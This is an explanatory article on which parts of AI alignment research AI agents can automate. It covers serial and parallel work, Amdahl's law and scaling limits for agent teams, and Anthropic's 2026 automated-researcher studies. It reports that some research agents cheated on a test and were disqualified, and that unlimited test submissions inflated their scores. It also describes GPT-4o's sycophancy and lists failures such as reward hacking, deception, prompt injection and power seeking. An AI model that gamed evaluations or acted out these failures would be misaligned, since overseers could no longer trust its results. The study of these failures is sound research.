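# Which parts of AI safety research can be automated, and which must still be done in sequence

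## The stages of a safety research project and what makes a step serial

Alignment research is the part of AI safety research that studies whether an AI system pursues the aims its developers intend, and how to train it to do so. Much of it is experimental work on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Researchers pick an unwanted behaviour, such as deceiving users or obeying instructions hidden in a document, then measure it, try to train it away and test whether the fix holds. The daily work is much like that of capabilities research, which makes AI systems able to do more. Both consist largely of writing code, preparing data, training models and reading results.

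AI systems now do some of this work. A research agent is an AI system that plans, writes code, runs experiments and reports results with little human direction. A laboratory can run many copies of an agent at once. How much time this saves depends on how much of the project is parallelizable, meaning that many workers can do the parts at the same time and combine them afterwards. The remaining steps are serial, meaning that each must wait for something else, so extra workers cannot shorten them.

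### Origins of the plan

The proposal to hand alignment research to AI predates the agents able to do it. In 2022 Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, suggested that instead of solving the whole alignment problem themselves, people could build a minimal system, an AI aligned and capable enough to help align its more capable successors. In 2025 Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* took up the idea and set the standard as AI labour that safely performs every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Carlsmith argues that aiming for this system first adds little difficulty in principle, because anyone able to build an aligned superintelligence unaided could also build this lesser system, though the reverse may not be true.

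OpenAI turned the proposal into a programme when *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". OpenAI gave the team four years and a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. In a podcast interview the same month, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike said he expected machine learning in general to get good at designing and running experiments automatically. He saw the special task for alignment as automating the decisions about which direction to take and what to do next.

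By 2026 researchers were carrying out the plan in experiments. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set a team of agents to work on an open alignment problem. The work was done at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which calls such agents automated alignment researchers (AARs). Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, extended the approach to ten kinds of misbehaviour.

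### One project in five stages

One of those ten is sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with the user at the expense of the truth. For example, a chatbot correctly says that Brendan Canty is a musician. The user replies, without giving a reason, that this does not sound right, and the chatbot changes its answer to poet. A project to reduce this habit involves ideation, implementation, experimentation, interpretation and verification. Researchers go back and forth between these kinds of work. Wen and colleagues found that agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps than when they could, for instance, run a small test of a doubtful assumption before writing the full experiment.

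Ideation is the choice of a question, a measure and a candidate fix. "Make the model less sycophantic" is too vague to start from, because the word covers more than one behaviour. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) compares 13 snapshots of openly available models, some taken after pretraining (the first phase, when a model learns to predict text) and others after the later training that makes it an assistant. Every pretrained model already leaned towards a claim placed in the prompt. Caving, or dropping an answer because the user objects, was largely absent after pretraining but present in every assistant. A team that plans to repair assistant training therefore has reason to target caving and to expect less effect on the lean towards claims in the prompt.

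Implementation turns the idea into working code and data. For *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) built pairs of answers for four small open models, in which the preferred answer stayed correct after the user pushed back. They then trained the models with direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the other. They also needed a program to score the results and a held-out test, whose questions were kept out of the training data so that a model could not do well by memorising them.

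In the experimentation stage the researchers run the training and take the measurement. Ma and colleagues tracked what they call the unsupported-yielding rate:

*unsupported-yielding rate = correct answers the model abandons under pressure ÷ all answers that were correct at first*

Before training, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B abandoned about nine in ten of its correct answers to fact-checking questions when the user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. Training lowered this rate by 32.9 percentage points on held-out questions.

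That looks like success, and the interpretation stage checks whether it is. Ma and colleagues also tested the opposite situation, in which the model starts with a wrong answer and then receives a reference note containing evidence for the right one. After the training, the rate at which Llama corrected itself fell by 53.7 points when the note was presented as neutral reference material and by 48.9 points when the user presented it as a personal opinion. The model's answers had become harder to change in general, even with good reasons. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports a similar side effect from removing a tiny set of the model's weights, which reduced sycophancy but also weakened the model's response to corrections from reliable sources.

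The side effect is common but not inevitable. When Ma and colleagues trained on both situations together, Llama-3.1-8B improved at both on three of four datasets, but Qwen3-8B did so on only one. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) prompted models to consider what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. Sycophancy on its measure fell almost to zero, and the models still responded to genuine evidence. A researcher can't see any of this from the unsupported-yielding rate alone, and so has to suspect the problem before measuring it.

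Verification means checking whether the result is correct and whether anyone should rely on it. Someone reruns the experiment, looks for errors or cheating in the code, tries the model on new material and decides whether the fix may go into a product. This process failed in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the automated evaluations had generally looked good and the users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers had remarked that its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test in the release process tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update based on the evaluations and trial results.

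### Outcome-gradable problems and fuzzy tasks

How much of a project a laboratory can leave to agents depends a good deal on whether anyone can tell good work from bad. Wen and colleagues use the term outcome-gradable for problems where a score, fixed in advance, shows how good a solution is. Their own example is weak-to-strong supervision: training a strong model with only the error-prone labels of a weaker one, as a small-scale stand-in for people supervising an AI more intelligent than they are. The score is the "performance gap recovered" on a held-out test:

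*PGR = (method − weak teacher) ÷ (strong model trained on correct labels − weak teacher)*

Suppose the weak teacher gets 60% of the test questions right, the strong model gets 80% after training on correct labels, and a new method that uses only the weak labels reaches 75%. The method has recovered 15 points of the 20-point gap, a PGR of 0.75. An agent can hill-climb on a score like this, which means repeatedly making small changes and keeping those that raise it.

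Fuzzy tasks have no such number. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) defines them as tasks without clear criteria of success, on which reasonable experts may disagree. One example is drawing a conclusion about the implications of a research paper. Writing the code for an experiment is at the other, "crisp" end of the scale. A fuzzy task can still be easy to judge. Few people could state a rule for recognising a bus in a photograph, for example, but they agree on whether there is one. Bowkis and colleagues are mainly concerned about the danger from hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

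In the sycophancy project, lowering the unsupported-yielding rate is outcome-gradable, but deciding whether that rate, even together with the test for accepting evidence, captures what people want from an honest assistant is fuzzy. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research cannot avoid such decisions, because nobody can safely put a powerful system in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens. Researchers instead measure an alignment proxy, such as the result of an honesty test, and then have to judge how much it shows about whether the model is aligned.

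### Three reasons why a step has to wait

The simplest reason a step must wait is that it needs the result of an earlier one. For example, researchers had to find the trade-off that Ma and colleagues reported before anyone could try to fix it, and finding it required a trained model and two measurements. The longest chain of such steps is the project's serial depth. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) applies this term to experiments whose computations must wait for earlier computations. Four independent training trials of 30 minutes each, about the time that Chen, Wen and Kirchner allowed per method, take half an hour on four machines. If each trial builds on the result of the last, the four take two hours on any number of machines.

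More agents can get around this only by starting several possible next steps before the result is in and discarding those that turn out to be pointless. This may be worthwhile with three or four options, but agents can't try everything. Trammell points out that even if each of a model's ten trillion parameters were a single bit, there would be 2 to the power of ten trillion possible settings. Faster thinking does help, because part of the sequence is thinking. An agent that takes one minute to read the results and pick the next trial, where a person takes an hour, saves 59 minutes at every step.

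Other steps are hard to divide because one mind has to understand the parts together. The GPT-4o update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. One change rewarded the model for thumbs-up ratings from users, and the company believes that the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Separate reviewers could have approved each change without seeing the problem. Adding agents does not provide an overview, and someone must also keep them from duplicating work and fit their results together. Trammell expects copies of one AI model to coordinate much more easily than people do, because they can share code, logs and context without years of training, but still sees a limit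 to how many a project can use at any given time. An agent that thinks faster does shorten these steps, because it gets through all the material sooner.

The third kind of wait is for a person's approval, and faster thinking does not shorten it. Before the GPT-4o launch, people at OpenAI had to decide whether a few testers' misgivings were reason enough to hold back an update with good test results. Agents that deliver more candidates per day only lengthen the queue for such decisions. The people responsible can shorten it if they have checks they trust enough to approve quickly or to let the check decide. For outcome-gradable problems, a protected test can do this between trials, and Anthropic's agents moved from one attempt to the next without waiting for a person. Carlsmith describes a looser arrangement for research in general, in which work continues while people evaluate it as it appears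 and step in only when they find a problem.

Such an arrangement suits mistakes that people can undo. OpenAI, for example, restored the earlier version of GPT-4o in about 24 hours. Bowkis and colleagues object that alignment mistakes may not be reversible where it matters most, since an over-optimistic assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone notices the error. The wait for approval is therefore worth keeping for release decisions, and better checks can shorten it only to the extent that they are trustworthy. In 2025, OpenAI trusted evaluations that did not measure the behaviour that led to the rollback.

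Using more agents, speeding up their thinking or improving the checks does not shorten a training run, because each adjustment to the model's weights starts from the one before. Trammell notes that more computing power lets a laboratory run more experiments at once, but that shortening any single experiment takes a technological advance such as faster chips. Researchers can also choose questions that short runs can answer. Wen and colleagues, for example, picked models small enough to train in under two hours. Chen, Wen and Kirchner expect this option to become more limited, because harder failures may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days, and observing them reliably may take many such runs.

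## How to calculate the speed-up of a whole project

An agent that writes code ten times as fast as a person speeds up a research project by less than ten times, because coding is only part of the project. Engineers calculate the overall gain with Amdahl's law. The computer architect Gene Amdahl presented the argument behind it in 1967, for programs that can only partly run on several processors at once.

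Suppose a project takes time T without AI, and each stage i takes a share fᵢ of that time. The stage then lasts fᵢ × T. If AI makes it sᵢ times as fast, it lasts fᵢ × T ÷ sᵢ, and all the stages together last T × Σ(fᵢ/sᵢ), where Σ stands for the sum over the stages. Dividing the old duration by the new one removes T:

*speed-up = 1 ÷ Σ(fᵢ/sᵢ)*

If AI speeds up the work that takes a share f of a project's original time, by a factor s, the whole project goes 1 ÷ (1 − f + f/s) times as fast. This speed-up stays below 1 ÷ (1 − f) however large s is. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies this limit to commercial aviation. If AI can address perhaps 30% of what holds the industry back, even a perfect AI makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because companies still have to build prototypes, run physical tests and convince regulators. Duraisamy calls this analysis simplistic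 and grants that some effects may compound.

### An illustrative project

The numbers below are invented to show the method. In this example, a safety project takes a team 100 days without AI. AI agents help a lot with coding, somewhat with experiments, and little with the rest.

| Stage | Days without AI | Sped up by | Days with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideation | 25 | 1.25 | 20 |
| Implementation | 30 | 10 | 3 |
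| Experimentation | 25 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Interpretation | 10 | 1.25 | 8 |
| Verification | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Whole project | 100 | 1.96 | 51 |

The project runs almost twice as fast. The five factors average 4.2 when weighted by the days each stage used to take, so a team that averaged its members' impressions of how much faster they work could easily expect twice the real speed-up.

Better coding tools would now help very little, because only three days of coding remain. Eliminating those days would shorten the project to 48 days and raise the speed-up from 1.96 to only 2.08. Making ideation 2.5 times as fast instead of 1.25 times would save ten days and raise the speed-up to 2.44. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, uses the phrase "marginal returns to intelligence" for what a further improvement in AI adds to research. In this project, that return is close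 to zero for coding.

Automation can also lengthen a stage, because agents produce more code and results that somebody has to check. If verification takes 20 days instead of 10, the project lasts 61 days and the speed-up falls to 1.64. If verification took 59 days, almost six times its original length, the agents would save no time.

### Where the formula misleads

Adding up the stages' durations is correct only if each stage starts after the previous one ends. Suppose the team can test the first pieces of code while it writes the rest, so that implementation and experimentation overlap completely. Without AI, the two stages take 30 days together and the project takes 75. With AI, they take ten days and the project takes 48. The speed-up is 1.56 instead of 1.96, because the experiments now take longer than the coding, and most of the time saved on coding doesn't shorten the project. When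 stages overlap, the speed-up is the duration of the longest chain of dependent steps before automation divided by the duration of the longest such chain afterward.

Amdahl's law also measures the speed-up of a project that stays the same, but people who can suddenly get code with almost no effort start to do different projects. The computer scientist John Gustafson made a similar point about Amdahl's law in 1988, arguing that people who get a larger computer tend to take on larger problems. A safety team that would once have tested its fix on two models might now test it on twenty.

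If the team in the example keeps dividing its time among the stages as before, in 100 days it does work that would have taken 416 days without AI, including 300 days of coding. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026) uses the term "current work acceleration" for how many times as long last week's work would have taken without AI. Here it is 4.2, although the original project gets done only 1.96 times as fast. The larger number correctly measures the volume of work, but it overstates progress if most of the additional work is code that nobody much needed.

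Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, shows that the mix of work has probably changed in this way. Anthropic reported that the daily code output of each contributor from April to June 2026 was, on average, eight times its 2021–2024 level. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every piece of code still requires the same amount of other work. Even instant coding could then only double their output of code, because they could at most double the time they spend on other work, so an eightfold increase would be impossible. AI-written code may be wordier, but after adjusting for this with one rough estimate that Kwa considers, the increase is still more than fourfold.

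Economists handle this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily more of one kind of work makes up for less of another. Kwa uses a formula for researchers who spend a share β of their time on coding, become g times as fast at it, and then divide their time in the best way:

*uplift = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))*

Uplift here means the factor by which AI raises what the researchers achieve. With σ = 0, no kind of work can replace any other, and the formula becomes Amdahl's law. As σ approaches 1, the uplift approaches g^β. If the team in the example receives help only with coding, which takes 30% of its time and becomes ten times as fast, the uplift is 1.37 for σ = 0, 1.58 for σ = 0.5 and 2.0 for σ = 1. Amdahl's law therefore gives the most conservative estimate in this range. Faster coding can sometimes replace thought, as when a team that can't tell which of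 four experiments is the most promising runs all four. It is much harder to see how more code could replace the judgement that a model is safe to release.

Some of the additional work is worth little. Kwa reports that people at METR now generate code they would never have written by hand, such as a diagram of the dependencies between a project's tasks, or new project-wide statistics for a single sanity check. Kwa thinks agents might speed up such tasks more than twentyfold while producing code with only 5–20% of the usual value. Using the twentyfold figure in Amdahl's law, as though it applied to code the project needed all along, would overestimate the whole project's speed-up.

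### Why a hundred agents do not work a hundred times as fast

A laboratory can put many agents on one stage, but the factor s for that stage rises far more slowly than the number of agents. *Agensh* (2026), which presents a system for organising large groups of agents, describes teams that had six hours to rebuild pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats. A single agent's version passed 33.9% of the tests, compared with 50.9% for 128 agents and 55.1% for 1,024. A team of eight first exceeded 30% at the 90-minute checkpoint and a team of 128 at the 30-minute checkpoint, so sixteen times as many agents were about three times as fast. Rebuilding a program is a favourable case, because the finished product already exists and tests measure how much of it the agents have reproduced.

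*Avalon-M1* (2026) reports the same pattern in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, where teams of one to a hundred agents worked on 24-hour tasks and scores rose by less and less as the team grew. The paper also describes OpenAI's work on the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The group that produced the proof had about ten thousand agents running at once. This shows that a very large group can succeed, but OpenAI did not try the problem with a single agent, so we don't know how much the group's size helped.

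*AIRA_2* (2026), which describes a system of research agents, puts the diminishing returns into a formula for the score P that N agents reach in time t:

*P = 100 × g ÷ (g + 1), where g = α × log(γt + 1) × log(βN + 1)*

The constants α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to results. Because the number of agents appears inside a logarithm, going from 100 agents to 200 adds about as much to g as going from 200 to 400. The researchers chose a formula with diminishing returns before fitting it, so the fit is not independent evidence that returns diminish. Their formula also assumes that the score approaches 100 as the number of agents grows, however little time there is. That assumption may be harmless when a laboratory is choosing between 20 and 40 agents, but it cannot be true for a project that includes a two-week training run.

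Part of the loss comes from duplicated work. Agents that run the same model tend to have the same ideas, and repeating a result adds little unless someone wanted a replication. Trammell suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. Letting agents see each other's results prevents some repetition but can lead them all to pursue the same early success. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) tested different ways of organising agents to speed up kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. Agents that shared results and had specialised roles produced kernels with 1.9–27.5% lower running times than agents exploring independently, and 1.3–33.9% lower than agents that shared results without specialised roles.

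Coordination also takes time. In his classic 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*, Fred Brooks warned that adding programmers to a late software project makes it later. The number of pairs in a team grows much faster than the team, from 45 for ten workers to 4,950 for a hundred. If a 100-day job divides perfectly but each worker must spend one day coordinating with every other, n workers need 100/n + (n − 1) days. Ten workers finish fastest, in 19 days, while a hundred need 100 days, as long as one worker alone. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a similar pattern in teams of AI agents. Efficiency per agent improved as the team grew, until coordination overhead outweighed the gains.

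Agents can avoid much of this overhead if they report to a coordinator instead of to each other. In *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), a coordinating agent called the Advisor used at most 0.51% of all tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and at most 2.29% of the money spent on models. The effort of coordinating people doesn't fall in the same way. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) models several people who each direct agents on a shared task, and finds that the effort of fitting their work together rises with the amount the agents produce.

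The remaining limit is serial depth, since even well-coordinated agents have to wait for a training run to finish. For this reason Redwood Research distinguishes between "serial labor acceleration", where AI is worth as much to a company as making all its employees X times faster, and "parallel labor acceleration", where it is worth as much as having X times as many employees. The parallel kind is much less useful for the same X, because making people four times as fast also lets them get through a sequence of thoughts in a quarter of the time, which having four times as many people does not.

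### Trammell's model of parallelization technology

Amdahl's law treats the serial share of a project as fixed, but better tools can reduce it. Trammell, an economist at the research organisation Epoch AI, gives the example of a robot factory whose owners want to double its productivity. No number of engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds. An accurate enough simulator of the production line would let them test many improvements at once. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology". The term covers anything that lets people or agents divide up research, coordinate it and combine the results, including software for running teams of agents.

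In Trammell's model, the research effort that counts is the smaller of two quantities:

*effective research = min(research effort available, research effort that parallelization technology can absorb)*

If a laboratory has 1,000 agents but can only keep 200 usefully busy, adding another 1,000 does not speed up its research. Better coordination software that raises the limit to 300 increases effective research by half. Trammell believes that through most of history the limit has been a shortage of researchers, so economists could leave parallelization out of their models. That may change once AI can do the research, since the number of researchers could then grow very quickly.

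Trammell applies the model to the possibility that AI systems improve the AI systems that do the research, so that progress keeps accelerating. In the standard models, whether this happens depends on how fast ideas get harder to find compared with how strongly progress responds to more research. Trammell adds the speed at which parallelization technology improves, which gives three cases:

- If it improves at least as fast as research effort grows, it never becomes the bottleneck and the standard result holds.
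- If it improves faster than technology in general but more slowly than research effort, progress still accelerates without limit, but takes longer to do so.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth does not keep accelerating.

Nobody knows which case applies. Easier coordination among copies of one model should raise the limit sharply once, but the outcome depends on how fast the limit keeps rising afterwards.

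To measure the limit, Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training NanoGPT, a small open language model, more efficiently. Each group would have the same amount of time, because research also slows down as the easy improvements run out, and letting some groups work longer would mix up the two effects. The researchers would look for the group size at which additional agents mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way, then improve the coordination tools and measure how much that size changes.

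The *Agensh* experiment comes close to the first half of this proposal, since it varied the number of agents and fixed the time. But it kept the coordination software the same, so it can't show how fast the limit rises when somebody works on raising it. A safety version would also need a problem other than rebuilding software, such as one of the outcome-gradable problems that Anthropic gave its agents.

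### Soares's toy model of serial time

A shortage of serial time matters most when there is a deadline. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute illustrates this with a toy model in which aligning an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly the breadth of human abilities, requires 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time. The other 100 divide into four pieces of 25 years each. Different people can also work on these at the same time, but nobody can finish any of them in less than 25 years.

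If AGI is 26 years away, forty researchers can finish all of this work with a year to spare. Each person can complete five short pieces in 25 years, so 36 people can complete all 180 while the other four do the long pieces. Now suppose all 900 parallelizable person-years could be done immediately, and AGI arrived two years sooner as a result. This would save the labour of 36 people, but when AGI arrived after 24 years, each long piece would still need another year of work, and hiring more researchers would not speed it up.

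Soares argues against the view that research advancing both alignment and capabilities is good on balance if it advances alignment more, because this view treats all alignment progress as interchangeable. In the toy model, 900 of 1,000 person-years is an enormous gain but still not worth two years of serial time. Soares expects the long pieces to be mostly theoretical work, such as finding the right concepts for thinking about minds, and suspects that a field sometimes needs a new generation of researchers to see its problem clearly.

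Losing two years changes the outcome only if AGI would otherwise arrive between 25 and 27 years from now. If AGI is 40 years away, the delay does no harm, and if it is ten years away, nobody will finish the long pieces even without the delay. For someone who thought every date between 10 and 50 years equally likely, the delay would lower the chance of finishing in time by five percentage points. The trade could still be worthwhile if there was a greater risk that the long pieces would be finished in time and the short ones would not. Soares's argument is therefore strongest for people who think that the parallelizable work will get done anyway, and weaker for those who see a shortage of researchers.

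One objection is that capabilities research has serial parts too, since Trammell's point about serial depth applies to every training run. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five researchers at leading AI companies about a scenario in which 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, replace each employee. The researchers expected that computing power for experiments would probably hold back progress even with 900 times as much thinking. If AGI has to wait for a long chain of expensive experiments, a contribution to some other part of capabilities research might bring it closer by two weeks instead of two years. In the toy model, that would leave enough time for the long pieces. The objection does not apply to research that shortens the chain itself, for instance by making the decisive experiments faster.

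Some alignment work may also have to wait for advances in capabilities. If researchers can find the right concepts only by studying systems that nobody has built yet, then some of the 25 years of work cannot start today. Delaying AGI would also delay the start of that work, so it would gain less time than the toy model implies. In reply to a related argument, Soares says that people will have little serial time left once such systems exist, perhaps a handful of years.

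The most important argument for automated research is that a faster thinker can do a year of human thought in less than a year. *Some thoughts on automating alignment research* estimates the speed-up for an AI that runs ten parallel streams, each producing 50 tokens per second. If matching one second of a human researcher's work takes 100 tokens, ten from each stream, the AI does it in a fifth of a second, so it thinks five times as fast as the human. It also works 24 hours a day instead of eight, which makes it 15 times as fast overall. At that rate, research that would take a human 25 years would take the AI 20 months.

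The essay admits that its figure of 100 tokens is more or less made up, so the factor of 15 only illustrates the reasoning. It also warns that human supervisors do not become faster and could hold up research that depends on them. By Amdahl's law, if five of the 25 years are spent waiting for experiments or human decisions, and only the work in the other 20 becomes 15 times as fast, the research takes six years and four months instead of 20 months. Making the AI infinitely fast would save only another 16 months.

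## Two alignment projects that AI agents ran from idea to result

In Anthropic's two 2026 studies of automated alignment researchers, people chose the problem, built the tests and checked the results. The agents came up with methods, wrote the code, trained the models and used each result to decide what to try next.

### Learning from a weak teacher

The April study was about weak-to-strong supervision. Wen and colleagues used two open models, a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. In the main task, the models had to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. The student had to learn from the teacher's error-prone labels without seeing the correct ones.

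The score was the PGR, the fraction of the gap between the teacher and a properly trained student that a method closes. In the earlier example, where the teacher gets 60% of answers right and the properly trained student gets 80%, a method with a PGR of 0.23 produces a student that gets 64.6% right, and one with a PGR of 0.97 produces a student that gets 79.4% right. The PGR is negative if the student ends up worse than its teacher.

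The PGR becomes unreliable if the two models perform too similarly, because small measurement errors then change it more. An error of half a percentage point changes the PGR by 0.025 if the gap between the models is 20 points, but by 0.25 if the gap is two points. Wen and colleagues therefore had good reason to pick two models whose performance differed widely.

To set a baseline for the agents, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work. The simplest trains the student on all the teacher's labels, and another uses only the labels the teacher was confident about. The best of the four reached a PGR of 0.23.

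Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then took over. Each worked in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and was given the researchers' code for the four methods and a vague suggestion of where to start, such as giving some training examples more weight than others. The agents posted their findings to a shared forum and stored their code where the others could download it. The sandboxes contained no correct labels, so to find out how well a method worked, an agent had to send the student's predictions to a separate server, which returned the PGR.

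After five days, the best method had a PGR of 0.97. The nine agents had worked for 800 hours in total, which cost about $18,000 in model use and computing, or $22 per agent-hour.

The comparison was uneven. The researchers were tuning known methods, while the agents could invent new ones and started with code that people had already got working. The agents also worked seven times as many hours as the two researchers, who spent 112 hours on their methods if they worked eight hours a day. The agents took only two fewer calendar days, so their main gain was a better result.

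The five days also don't include the work of building the test. Wen and colleagues put a lot of effort into removing patterns that would let an agent score well without solving the problem. In a second dataset, about computer programs, they balanced correct and incorrect solutions at every level of difficulty, so that a model couldn't use a task's difficulty to guess whether a solution was correct.

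The figure of 0.97 is probably somewhat too high. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and keep whatever happened to do well on the test questions. Wen and colleagues point out that this in effect made the test set a validation set, which is data used to choose between methods. Some agents also cheated, but Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that the team detected and disqualified those entries. Results on new data are better evidence of what the agents achieved.

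### How one of the discovered methods works

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail, with PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93. They call one of them, Overlap Density, "alien", but its steps are easy to follow. It looks for the labels that are most worth learning from and discards the rest:

1. The strong model processes every training example before its own training begins. For each example, the program records an embedding, a long list of numbers from inside the model. Examples that the model treats as similar have similar embeddings.
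2. The program gives each example four scores. One is how well a simple statistical model, fitted to other examples, can predict the teacher's label from the embedding. Another is the share of the example's nearest neighbours to which the teacher gave the same label. A further score measures how close those neighbours are, which favours typical examples over oddities. The last favours examples about which the teacher was fairly sure but not certain, ideally giving its answer a probability of about 89%.
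3. The program puts the four scores on a common scale, adds them up with different weights and keeps the best half of the examples, with equal numbers for each of the two possible labels.
4. The strong model trains on this half, using the teacher's labels unchanged.

Suppose the teacher prefers the first answer in one pair, but prefers the second in nine of the ten pairs that the strong model treats as most similar. The teacher's label for the original pair may well be a mistake, and Overlap Density will probably drop that pair. This works only if the strong model already groups the examples sensibly, in which case the method uses knowledge that the teacher lacks. Overlap Density's PGR was 0.75.

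Some of the other methods were hardly more complicated than those the researchers had tuned. MDL Curriculum first trains on the half of the examples the teacher was most confident about, much like one of the researchers' four methods. It then trains on all the examples at half the learning rate, which makes smaller adjustments to the model. Its PGR was 0.68. The idea is not hard to think of, but many variations sound equally plausible, and finding out which ones help requires trying them, which agents can do in parallel.

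### From chatbot answers to mathematics, code and Claude Sonnet 4

Wen and colleagues applied two of the best methods to two new tasks, judging whether solutions to mathematics problems are correct and whether computer programs are correct. They adjusted only the methods' settings. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which Anthropic notes is still double the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code. It relied heavily on the guesses the strong model made before training, which were much less accurate for code than for mathematics.

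A trial on one of Anthropic's production models was less successful. Wen and colleagues used a method called EM Posterior to train Claude Sonnet 4 to predict which answers people find more helpful, and performance improved by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's shorter account calls EM Posterior the agents' most effective method, but it had reached a PGR of only 0.78 on the original task, while another method had reached 0.97. The trial therefore doesn't show how that other method would do on a production model.

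EM Posterior estimates how likely the teacher is to be wrong about each example and combines this with the strong model's initial preference between the two answers. If the strong model has a clear preference and the teacher's label looks unreliable, the method corrects the label. In the Sonnet 4 trial, the initial preferences were too weak for the method to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited these preferences poorly, because they only had the model choose the letter A or B without reasoning first.

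They also see a more general problem, that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the data and models used to develop them. Small models can also make an approach look worse than it is. Approaches based on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, mostly failed on the small models but might work on more capable ones. Small models allow many quick trials, but a laboratory then has to spend more time finding out which results hold for the model it wants to train.

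### Ten alignment failures

In the August study, agents had to correct misbehaviour directly. The revised paper, which has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), describes ten projects, each aimed at correcting one alignment failure in one small open model.

Each project began with four agents surveying the literature. Five others, running Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel until they stopped making progress or 48 hours had passed. In each round, an agent read the survey and a leaderboard of earlier attempts, searched the web and compared a few candidate methods. It then described the most promising one in a short paper without results. The system kept this paper unchanged so that the agent couldn't revise its reasons afterwards.

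Monitoring agents compared the code with the paper and checked that it obeyed the rules. The rules prohibited using test data and imitating a more capable model, so any improvement had to come from the method. If the code passed, the research agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and submitted it to a separate program for scoring. It then posted the result and started again in a fresh session, with a file of notes on what it had already tried. In the April study the agents had submitted predictions, but here they submitted the trained model and never saw the test questions.

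Three to five public benchmarks measured each failure in different ways. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the distance to a perfect result that the training had covered:

*share closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)*

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which for n benchmarks is the nth root of their product. Shares of 80%, 80% and 10% have an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%. If any share is zero or negative, the overall score is zero, so a method can't make up for failing one benchmark by excelling at the others. The winning method for sycophancy closed 68% of the gap on one benchmark and 33% on another, but its overall score was only 26%, so it must have closed less than a tenth of the gap on the third.

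The agents improved the score in all ten projects. The table gives the model sizes and the results that Chen and colleagues report for the winning methods.

| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed | Size of model trained (billion parameters) | Size of larger model tested later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% | 2 | 4 |
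| Deception | Says under pressure what it otherwise treats as false | 82% | 2 | 9 |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% | 2 | 4 |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request in a misleading disguise | 67% | 3.8 | 7 |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% | 7 | 14 |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% | 3.8 | 14 |
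| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful action for a needless advantage | 41% | 3 | 14 |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source it was given doesn't support | 40% | 3 | 8 |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% | 7 | 14 |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to the user's stated belief | 26% | 2 | 4 |

The percentages depend on the benchmarks and the model, so they do not show which failures are harder in general. The 96% for reward hacking means that one small model came close to a perfect score on that project's benchmarks, not that the problem is almost solved.

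### What the capability check allows

Training can make a model safer by making it less useful. To catch this, the scoring program also tested general knowledge, school mathematics and the ability to follow detailed instructions. It rejected a method if, on any of these tests, the trained model's 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the original model's.

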